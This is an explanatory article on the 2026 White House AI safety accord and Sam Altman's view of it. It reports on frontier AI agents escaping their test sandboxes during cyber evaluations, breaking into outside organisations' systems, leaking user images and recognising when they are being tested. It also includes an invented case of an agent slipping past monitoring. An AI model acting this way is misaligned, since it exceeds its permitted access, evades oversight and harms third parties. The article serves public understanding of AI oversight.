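# Sam Altman's view that the Trump AI accord is a start

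## How the accord came about

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement on AI safety. Three days later, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told *Vanity Fair* that the accord was "a good start" and that more would be needed over time. In the same interview, reported in *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start* (Stan, 2026), he granted that in some sense the accord "has no real power".

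The accord's six signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Nvidia is best known for the chips AI runs on, and the other five, in this field, for their AI models. All six promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their own boards. "Super intelligence" in the accord's title is the Trump administration's name for all AI. Most people in the field write "superintelligence" as one word and use it only for an AI that far exceeds human abilities. Both senses come up in the events that led to the accord.

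### Frontier models, agents and alignment

Those events concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model can write, program, answer questions and work through scientific problems. It acquires these skills during training on very large amounts of text and other data, without its developer building in each one, so the developer learns what a new model can do largely by testing it.

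An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, to pursue a goal someone has given it. The agent takes a step, reads the result and chooses the next step, sometimes for hours and with little human direction. While a chatbot's mistake results in a bad answer, an agent's mistake can alter a computer system, including one that belongs to somebody else.

Alignment is how closely a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. It is separate from capability, so an agent can be very capable and badly aligned. In July 2026, OpenAI had to announce that one such agent had tried to raise its score on a test by breaking into another company's computers.

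### The summer incidents

Federal policy at the time was already voluntary. In June Trump had signed an executive order that let the government vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before their public release, if the developer agreed. Less than two weeks earlier, according to Newsday, Trump had postponed a White House ceremony out of concern that a similar policy could weaken the country's technological lead. The order dealt with vetting before public release, while the summer's trouble arose during the companies' own tests.

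In mid-July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, reported a security incident. On 21 July OpenAI said that its models had caused it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that OpenAI was measuring the pre-release models' skill at cyber tasks when they got out of the test environment. No person had directed them to enter Hugging Face's systems, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report and said its Safety and Security Committee would oversee its review. On 29 July it added that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were helping it check what the models had done in its own network and in Hugging Face's. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from advanced AI, were to assess the models'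 behaviour.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival and the maker of the Claude models, reviewed its own records after OpenAI's announcement. On 30 July it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that on three occasions a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of an outside organisation, a different one each time. Anthropic did not name the organisations. According to Defense One (2026), the review covered 141,006 test runs going back to April.

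That works out at one incident for every 47,000 runs, but the rate is less reassuring than it sounds. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) describes a review that looked specifically for signs that models could reach the internet from environments meant to keep them off it, so it covered only one sort of failure. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations had detected the activity at the time. The cases came to light because a competitor had disclosed one of its own.

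There is less public evidence on Meta. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026), an article on a small trade site, counted five known cases between July and August across disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In all five, agents left test environments and reached the systems of real outside organisations. Cross also cited a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. That rate is far higher than Anthropic's, but the two figures come from different tests and measure different things.

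### A resignation and calls to slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their testing while they added monitoring and safeguards. Then, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in a series of posts on X. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Associated Press, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Within about a day the announcement had more than 115 million views.

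Coxon's warning was based more on incentives than on anything seen on the job. In an interview with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon said that Anthropic had not, to Coxon's knowledge, compromised safety to stay ahead of its competitors. Coxon was worried about the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Coxon had been at the company for four months and left two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested, so a financial motive for the warning is hard to find, though Coxon still held equity in OpenAI. Coxon also said that models now routinely recognise when they are being tested. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that a model will behave well afterwards.

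This resignation differed from earlier ones in how people inside the company replied. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, said Coxon was correct and Anthropic had no plan yet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The software blogger paddo (2026) pointed out in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei then published a plan to keep building.

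Amodei nevertheless called on the leading firms to slow their AI development. Musk and Altman also wanted to let safety measures catch up, and by 14 September Altman's appeal for "pacing" was national news and Trump had insisted in response that he was not playing down the risk, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, played down the talk of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for the safety of its own products, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (2026). Both later signed the accord alongside Amodei.

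### Pressure before the midterms

All this happened in the two months before the midterm elections on 3 November, when control of Congress was at stake. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, endorsed Coxon's concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, in the narrow sense of the word. In a national Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports these figures alongside opposition to the data centres that supply AI with computing power. Communities across the country were fighting the centres over electricity demand and utility bills, and the backlash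 was a problem for Republican candidates in particular.

In the last full week of September, OpenAI and outside researchers reported that the company's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online, breached an Australian government website and tried to get into other sites, including some of the US government's. On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in another *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which frontier models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic.

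The figure came from unnamed sources and included failed attempts as well as successful ones. Some of the incidents arose in exercises where testers were trying to provoke misbehaviour, and most had caused no known harm in the real world. Even a low rate of such incidents can produce a large total across hundreds of thousands of test runs. Anthropic reported, for example, that its Claude Opus 5.5 model tried to get out of its test environment in 1.5% of runs of an experiment in which the task had no other solution. Even so, executives and safety researchers told Mills that they had limited confidence in the companies' ability to prevent all such behaviour, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

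During a visit by President Xi Jinping that same week, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. There were still no new U.S. rules for the companies.

### 29 September

Trump spent Tuesday 29 September on AI. At the morning launch of America.gov, a chatbot that helps people use government services, he promised never to "stifle" the technology. He then hosted a closed-door lunch for the industry's leaders, with Huang on his right and Musk on his left. The other guests included Amodei, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and House Speaker Mike Johnson. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also came, but neither signed the accord.

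Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, represented the company and signed the accord on its behalf. Altman did not sign. In 2025, Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political action committee aligned with Trump.

After the lunch, Trump led the executives out to the White House driveway and took questions for about half an hour while they stood behind him. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote him as saying the companies understood "that they have to self-police". He described a committee of about ten people to oversee the arrangement and said he would soon name someone to run it. Trump did not post the text on Truth Social until late in the day, so reporters could not check its contents at first. Rugaber and colleagues observed that the companies already did some of what it contained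 in some form, or had promised to before.

Amodei sounded the most cautious of the signatories. He told reporters that the technology carried very real risks and that how to address them was "still under discussion". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that he also called the accord only "a start". Altman expressed the same view to Vanity Fair three days later.

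On the same day, Trump signed an executive order requiring the federal government to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" in official usage, and asked Congress to put the new term into law. The order placed no duty on any company.

Altman was in California that Tuesday, speaking at DevDay, OpenAI's conference for software developers. The company launched a range of products there that let AI work for longer and more independently, including a personal assistant. The launch came at an awkward time. A day earlier OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman told the television channel CNBC that the company was "pacing our progress", which sometimes meant not training a model at all. The New York Times reported midway through his keynote that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside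 systems. The internal controls that Brockman was promising in Washington depend on executives acting on such warnings.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. In its leaked prospectus, the company laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", though the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. That Friday, he gave his second interview to Vanity Fair in San Francisco, and the magazine's editor, Mark Guiducci, asked him whether the accord fell short.

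## What the accord asks of the companies

Whether the accord falls short depends on what the companies promised in it. Trump published it on Truth Social as two pages, one of them for signatures, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The text has fewer than 400 words, according to *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), an AFP explainer published by New Vision. The accord has a second title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which some outlets used instead of the White House's.

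Mark Zuckerberg came up with the idea for the accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Semafor and Politico. The idea came out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to him at the state dinner for President Xi in the week before the signing. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang and circulated a draft before the White House lunch. Huang helped gather support among the guests, and two of Politico's sources said he and administration officials had also helped shape the text. The companies therefore wrote much of what they promised, and did so within days.

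### The four layers

The text opens with the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It then sets out four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

The first layer is internal controls, a company's own procedures for monitoring and limiting its models. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the clause in full. Companies are to track their models' capabilities and alignment, both during training and in use. The areas the clause names are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Monitoring capabilities means testing, for example, whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or a nerve agent. Monitoring alignment means looking for unwanted behaviour, such as working around a restriction.

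The same clause commits companies to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino connects this wording with the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. By then, Anthropic had raised its count from three cases to four.

This is the most specific promise in the accord and probably the hardest to keep. It requires companies to prevent the behavior altogether, and in the week before the signing executives admitted to limited confidence that they could. The word "unintended" makes sense because companies deliberately have models attack computers in tests, and businesses use them to look for weaknesses in their own networks. But the text does not specify whose intention counts. If a criminal tells an agent to break into a bank, the criminal intended the break-in, but the developer presumably did not.

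A company may add to the list of risks. The list leaves out AI that speeds up the development of its own successors, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over that prospect. None of the four layers deals with the pace of development either, although Amodei and Altman had both called for a slowdown earlier that month.

In the second layer, each company is to "empower an internal team" to check that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems. This separates the people who run a safeguard from the people who check it. The text does not list the team's powers, so the team could have full access to test-run records and authority to interrupt training, or neither.

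The third layer is an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses the same thing. An auditor usually examines procedures and records, and might discover that nobody reads the alarms at night. An evaluator usually tests the model itself, and might discover that it can switch the alarms off. The wording allows a company to use only one of the two. The company also chooses and pays whoever does the work, which raises doubt about their independence.

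An independent committee of the company's board of directors oversees the whole arrangement and makes sure that the company deals with any problems. It receives reports from the staff who operate the controls and from the internal and external checkers. This reporting line could be the most useful provision in the accord. The OpenAI executives who reportedly brushed aside safety warnings would have found that harder to do if the people giving the warnings had also reported to the directors.

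The design resembles the one large American companies use for their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. But outside accountants check a company's books against published rules that the company did not write, and the accord has no equivalent rules.

### Standards and later laws

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop updated safety standards and best practices as their models become more capable. The accord sets no timetable for these meetings and does not require any company to adopt the results. The companies are to discuss standards together, but each arranges the checks on its own models. Elon Musk's remark that the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework" therefore does not quite match the wording.

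webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the accord's final paragraph, which is about law: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Basu called this a vague reference that keeps a tougher federal regime possible. It does not commit the companies to support any bill or specify what would show that it was time to legislate. "These steps" are only the four layers, so a law codifying them would make the existing promises compulsory without necessarily adding to them.

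The signatories are firmer in the next sentence, where they say they are committed to the controls and audits whether or not anyone requires them. A company that signed therefore cannot reasonably say it is waiting for Congress.

### What the text lacks

A company that breaks its promise faces no penalty under the accord. The New Vision explainer found no mechanism for holding a company liable, and it quoted Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asking, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" Trump called the accord "morally binding". Barbry did think that companies could not simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing. If so, a breach would embarrass the company and make binding rules more likely.

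The text does not name an enforcer. Each company's reports go no further than its own board. Trump signed the document too, but it gives his government no right to see an audit, inspect a laboratory or order a change.

The accord also does not define adequate controls, beyond using the word "robust". This weakens the other layers too, because the internal team and the auditor must both check whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose a company's policy is to review one in every hundred of its agents' test runs for signs of a break-in. An auditor who confirms that staff do this has found the control operating as intended, even if many of the unreviewed runs contain break-ins. The auditor might add that one in a hundred is too few, but the company has not promised to ask for that opinion or act on it.

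The accord does not require companies to publish anything, including their audits. The signatories write that the four layers will give the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended", but the only reports in the text go to the board committee. The companies have also not promised to tell the government or the owner of a hacked system about an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their summer incidents without having made such a promise, but the public would still depend on companies choosing to disclose them.

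The accord gives nobody, including the internal team and the auditor, a new power to stop a release. It says a company should have problems "remediated", but it sets no time limit and doesn't require the company to hold the model back in the meantime. A board of directors can already stop a product under ordinary company law, and its safety committee could recommend that. OpenAI used its own discretion when it halted the rollout of a new model the day before the signing, and such a decision would still be at its discretion under the accord.

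### An illustration: a model reaches an outside system

This invented case illustrates how the layers would work together. A company wants to measure how well a new agent can break into computers. It builds a closed network with practice targets and blocks the agent's internet access, but an engineer has left one route open so the test machines can download software. The agent fails to break into its practice target, but it finds the open route, gets onto the internet and uses a leaked password to enter a parts supplier's server.

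The internal controls should have prevented this, or the monitoring should have raised an alarm when the agent first contacted an unfamiliar address. Both can fail if the engineer told the system to treat traffic on that route as routine downloads, because the break-in then looks like one. Something like this is quite plausible, since Anthropic did not notice its own first three cases until it went back through its records.

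The internal team should test the network's barriers before the agent runs and read a sample of the records afterwards. It might find the open route at either point. It could also miss the route if its list of known barriers omits it or its sample omits this run. Or it might find the problem and report it to an executive who wants the model released by Friday and postpones the repair.

The outside audit may come months later, since the accord does not say how often audits should happen. An auditor hired to review the company's written procedures may find them excellent and never look at the traffic. The accord gives auditors no right to the traffic records, so an auditor who wants them would have to get that right into the contract.

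The board committee can act only on what is reported to it. If everyone else has missed the break-in, the directors receive a reassuring report. If someone has caught it, the directors can insist that the company close the route. Once the company has done so, it has met the accord's terms, even if the parts supplier never learns that an AI agent was on its server.

The checks catch more break-ins if they are independent of each other. Suppose, for illustration, that the controls, the internal team and the auditor each miss one break-in in five. If their misses were unrelated, only one break-in in 125 would get past all three. But the team and the auditor may both be relying on the monitoring system's records. When the system has recorded nothing unusual, they will probably miss the break-in too, and the share that gets past all three rises towards one in five. An evaluator who attacked the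 test network independently would be a better safeguard here than an auditor who read the records, and the accord lets each company decide which to have.

### Who signed and who did not

More than thirty people attended the White House meeting, but only six company leaders signed the accord, and Microsoft and Amazon did not join. Microsoft holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic and is also developing its own models. OpenAI's promises cover the models OpenAI trains, but the accord does not cover the models Microsoft trains for itself.

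That afternoon, Zuckerberg told reporters this was an accord "that the whole industry could come to". *AISN #83*, an issue of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describes all six signatories as American companies (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories' Chinese competitors are not party to the accord, nor is any other foreign developer. The same six companies attended when the administration convened the signatories in December.

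### The task force

The accord does not provide for government oversight or mention Trump's committee of about ten people. After the signing, the administration set up an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The vice-chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson.

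The task force took its first "action" before its first official meeting. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported on 13 October that an incident at Anthropic had prompted the action. According to a State Department spokesman, a model that the company was testing had submitted visa applications. If nobody at Anthropic meant the model to do that, the incident fits the accord's clause on "unintended" access. The government responded within two weeks of the signing, even though the accord gives it no part in handling incidents.

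On 15 October the task force held that first meeting and adopted its charter, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported for Semafor. This started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the rapid development of AI. Counted from the meeting, the period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, an advisory panel, on three areas of risk:

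- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends
- model control and accountability

The first two overlap with the risks listed in the accord. The accord has very little on accountability, so the council's report could go further than the companies did, although the council can only advise.

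### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no deadlines. On Thursday 3 December, Clayton, the three vice-chairs and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, met representatives of the six signatories and agreed on some. Semafor reported the deadlines that day, and the White House published them in the evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments from the White House statement.

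| What each company has agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan (the "roadmap") for its technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene its independent board committee to check compliance with the accord | End of January 2027 |

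*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, gives the same dates and quotes more of the statement. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". That seems fair, because before December a company could say indefinitely that it was working on its audit. From 1 January anyone can ask whether it has an auditor, though the company has not promised to name the auditor.

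Some of the commitments are firmer than others. The companies agreed to hire an auditor, but for the board review they say only that they "will aim to" have the committee meet. The minimum standards are the most substantial addition, because they would give an auditor something to measure a company against. They are "internal" standards, which suggests that each company will write its own. They are due a month after the auditors, so the auditors may start work before there is a standard to apply.

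The scope of the controls is also unsettled. The White House statement refers to monitoring models around "critical areas", but IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese account of the Semafor story, notes that these areas are not yet fully defined. The wording of the hacking clause has changed too. In September the companies promised to prevent access to systems in "unintended" ways, while the December statement uses "unexpected". This may be loose drafting, but read strictly, the new word is weaker, because a company that knows its model breaks out in a small share of tests can hardly call the next breakout unexpected.

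The same meeting also discussed cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data and communications secure, which the accord does not mention. AI companies had recently discovered weaknesses in it. The task force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that these weaknesses did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The task force is evidently becoming a place where the companies and the government discuss new risks, and these discussions may be as useful as the deadlines.

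The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The task force's 120 days end less than two weeks after the January deadlines, so it may well have to complete its work before any of the new auditors has reported.

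## What Altman said and what he wants added

Mark Guiducci, *Vanity Fair*'s global editorial director, first interviewed Altman on 11 September, three days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Altman said that the power of private companies should have limits and that the biggest decisions should reflect the will of the people. When they met again on 2 October, Guiducci put it to Altman that the accord left regulation to the companies, although Altman had earlier called on governments to do more, and asked whether it fell short.

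### The answer in Vanity Fair

Altman called the accord "a good start" and "much better than nothing", then said, "I remain of the belief that we are going to need more over time." Stan reports that he conceded that in some sense it "has no real power", but said that agreements like this have social force behind them and that people will point to it. He also expected it to have some power between the companies.

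The first reason applies when an employee, a reporter or a senator thinks a company has been careless, because they can now quote a text that the company signed. The second depends on how the companies see each other. A company that spends three months on safeguards has to worry that a rival will use those months to overtake it, and it should worry less if the rival has promised the same safeguards. But it needs a way to tell whether the rival is keeping the promise, and the accord does not require anyone to publish an audit. The companies' regular meetings on standards might help a little, because people who compare methods usually find out how much work the others have done.

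*Vanity Fair* published both interviews on 5 October. It disclosed on air that its parent company, Condé Nast, has a content deal with OpenAI. Guiducci's question was pointed all the same, and Altman gave much the same answer to *Politico*, which published its own interview that day. (*Politico*'s owner, Axel Springer, signed a content deal with OpenAI in 2023.)

*Politico*'s Brendan Bordelon asked more bluntly than Guiducci whether the accord would change OpenAI's safety practices or was just for show. According to ИноСМИ's *Потеря контроля. Глава OpenAI признал* (2026), a Russian translation of the conversation, Altman said it was not for show, but that OpenAI would do everything it could for safety with or without a voluntary agreement. He said he was glad the accord existed because people want assurances from the industry.

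This answer makes the accord less important than it first sounds. If OpenAI would have done the same work anyway, the accord does not make OpenAI any safer. It is then useful only for reassuring the public and for any effect on the other five signatories. Altman's remark about power between the companies fits that reading.

Bordelon also asked Altman whether the accord's origins with Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang had caught OpenAI off guard. Altman said no. He said that he and his peers shared many aims and had been discussing such commitments for months, most intensively in the preceding weeks. He would have liked more, but he called the accord a good start that the industry could get behind. By his account, the accord contains what six competitors could all accept after months of discussion, and at least one was ready to go further.

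### What "more" means

Altman did not tell Guiducci what "more" would consist of, but he and OpenAI had been fairly specific elsewhere in the preceding weeks.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that on 12 September Altman backed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down and matched Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. OpenAI would give outside testers the same access as its own staff, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. The accord does not promise auditors that level of access.

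The next evening, Sunday 13 September, Altman wrote on social media that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework "that sets consistent safety requirements for frontier AI". He said the company was "excited by ideas like independent auditors" and did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start work. ABC News also quotes him as wanting to make sure that capabilities did not "get ahead of alignment and monitoring". In *Sam Altman*, a report on the same post, Constantin (2026) notes that Altman insisted that pacing is not stopping.

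Sixteen days later, the accord included the auditors he wanted, in a voluntary form. It did not include the federal framework he wanted, so the most obvious reading of "more" is that framework.

Altman's post doesn't make clear what "consistent" means, though. It could mean that every developer faces the same requirements, so that a careful company doesn't lose ground to a careless one. It could also mean that a single national rule replaces the states' own rules, and that rule might be weaker than the strictest of them.

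OpenAI's position on California supports the first reading. In August the company backed SB 53, a state law on safety plans and incident reports, and asked for it to also cover the monitoring of models during development, according to *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The endorsement required little of OpenAI, because the company already had to obey the law, which had been in force since January. The request for monitoring was a bigger step, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing and a reporting duty takes effect only once something has gone wrong.

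The accord's first layer also includes monitoring during training, so OpenAI's request would turn a promise into a legal duty, at least in California.

OpenAI has taken the same approach to audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company endorsed the Frontier Act, which would require AI companies to submit their technology to outside safety reviews. A company that found its auditor inconvenient could drop out of the accord, but it would still have to follow a statute.

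In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman also says OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case. A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power have long had to write them. Altman's version would have to show that people can control and monitor the model and that it is aligned with human intent.

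Altman's test reverses the burden of proof. The accord lets a company go ahead with a model while it checks its controls and fixes any problems it finds, whereas Altman wants the company to hold the model back until someone has made the case for going ahead. He also called for common standards for development, testing, monitoring and alignment, and for companies to be more open about serious accidents, neither of which the accord requires.

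In his *Politico* interview, Altman also proposed a new system of responsibility for companies whose models carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), ИноСМИ's translation of *Politico*'s article. He called such behaviour clearly unacceptable and accepted that OpenAI would be answerable in some form if something went wrong with its models during training. He hoped policymakers would take the matter up, although Congress was deadlocked. The accord has no penalties, so even a modest system of this kind would be a large addition.

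### Bounded and catastrophic risks

When *Politico* asked how his view of new rules differed from Anthropic's, Altman said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He would not give up those benefits for a guarantee of no major hacks, no misuse and no scams, because he expects people to do far more good than harm with AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes his rule of thumb: "Accept bounded risks, accept risks that we understand in exchange for the benefits." He would not accept "the really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control to AI.

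In this view, a bounded risk is one whose worst outcome people can foresee and recover from. For example, some criminals will use a chatbot to write more convincing scam emails, and victims will lose money. Banks and the police can deal with that, and the only sure way to prevent it would be to deny everyone the chatbot. By contrast, an AI that escapes human control might leave nobody able to repair the damage.

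Altman would tolerate some major hacks but called the models' own break-ins unacceptable. The difference is presumably who does the hacking. Some people will misuse models if access is wide, but when a model breaks into a company that nobody told it to attack, its developer has lost control of it, if only briefly and on a small scale.

A rule that tolerates bounded risks requires somebody to decide beforehand which risks are bounded. OpenAI and Anthropic both believed that their tests were contained, so both would have called the risk bounded. How well the rule works therefore depends on how well developers know the bounds, and the summer's incidents suggest that they knew them poorly. Altman told *Fortune* that the Hugging Face break-in was OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call.

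Altman's argument for tolerance is partly about power. He told *Politico* that disaster could come from losing control of AI, or from restricting it so heavily in the name of safety that a few companies, a few people or a single country end up with too much power over it. He said some people think AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should hold it and share out the gains, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off". He had also objected to the idea that "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety", in remarks that SiliconANGLE took as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei.

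An Anthropic spokesperson told *Politico* in response that the company's proposed rules would apply only to frontier models. The reply is fair but limited. Amodei, Altman's main rival, has proposed a regulator that could block a model's release. That is much less extreme than giving one laboratory control of AI, the position Altman was arguing against. OpenAI and Anthropic differ over how much ordinary misuse the law should try to prevent, but both want binding rules for the worst risks.

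The worry about concentrated power also counts against the accord, because a handful of chief executives and the president settled it among themselves. Bordelon raised this with Altman, who said he shared the concern.

### What he has left open

Altman's requests are firmer on what companies should do than on who would make them do it.

| Subject | What Altman or OpenAI has asked for | What those statements leave open |
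|---|---|---|
| Federal rules | Consistent safety requirements for frontier AI | Which agency would enforce them, and whether state laws would give way |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors, with the same access as staff for outside testers | Who chooses and pays them, and who sees the results |
| Monitoring during development | A legal duty in California | What finding would oblige a company to stop training |
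| Safety cases | No training or deployment without a credible one | Who decides whether it is credible |
| Hacks by models acting alone | A new system of responsibility | Whether companies would pay fines, compensate victims or face something else |

The fourth row matters most. If OpenAI judges its own safety case, the test is an internal control, which the accord already covers. If a public authority judges it and can reject it, OpenAI needs the government's permission to release a model, or even to train one. Altman has argued before the Senate once for requiring that kind of permission and once against it.

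### His record on regulation

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI efforts above a certain level of capability. The agency would be able to take a licence away from a company that broke its safety standards. He also proposed tests for dangerous capabilities and audits by independent experts. Several senators said it was unusual for a company to ask for regulation.

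Two years later, in May 2025, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. Ted Cruz, its Republican chairman, asked how harmful it would be for America to adopt a heavy-handed system of prior approval like Europe's, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". A licence is a form of prior approval, so his answer is hard to reconcile with his 2023 position, though he could say that he had meant a light regime for a few very powerful models then and was rejecting a broad one in 2025.

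In the meantime, Chinese developers had become serious competitors, and Trump had returned to office promising to remove obstacles to AI. Altman's change of mind was therefore convenient, though it may also have been sincere. The Star's *Takeaways from Hard Fork's interview with OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2025) reports that in a live interview the following month, Altman said of Trump and AI, "I think he really gets it."

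His 2026 position lies between these two. He again asks for the independent audits he wanted in 2023 and for roughly the same safety standards, but he did not ask for the licence in his statements around the time of the accord. His 2023 testimony could reasonably serve as the outer limit of what "more" might mean, since he has asked for that much before.

OpenAI's policy papers have met with some suspicion. In April 2026 the company published a set of ideas for an economy with superintelligence, which Altman compared to the New Deal. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wrote that the ideas would take a lot of political effort and would not happen on their own. Unless OpenAI made that effort, he thought, the paper was communications work "to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He wanted the industry to put its political money and lobbying skill behind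 the agenda, according to Fortune (2026), which quotes him.

Nguyen (2026), in *Mother Jones*, called the recommendations a desperate public relations move. Nguyen also cited an investigation by *The New Yorker*, which found that Altman had publicly welcomed regulation and quietly lobbied against it, and reporting that OpenAI had pressed the European Union to scale back its AI law. The lobbying charge is more serious than inconsistency because it concerns what the company did while Altman was saying the opposite.

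Vice President JD Vance also expressed distrust on 14 September, the day after Altman's post. He said he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and that it seemed to him like a Trojan horse.

Kate Aronoff (2026) argues in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of regulating their companies. That is a good reason to give more weight to the bills OpenAI supports than to how Altman feels about the accord. A company can reverse its support for a bill too, but lawmakers and reporters will notice if its lobbyists start working against one it has endorsed.

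By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's lobbyists were increasingly following Anthropic in supporting new safety requirements at every level of government, according to *Politico*.

### What OpenAI did unasked

OpenAI also held back some of its own work in the summer and autumn of 2026, when no law required it to.

In August OpenAI said it had paused AI training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it announced new security measures. Later that month the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was waiting on new safety checks, according to ThePrint's account of an interview with *TIME*. "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum," Altman told the magazine. Astra came out at the start of September.

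Around the time of that release, Altman told Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI* quotes him predicting that OpenAI would from then on "be paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". Four days later, he was promoting the new businesses that cheap AI-written software would make possible.

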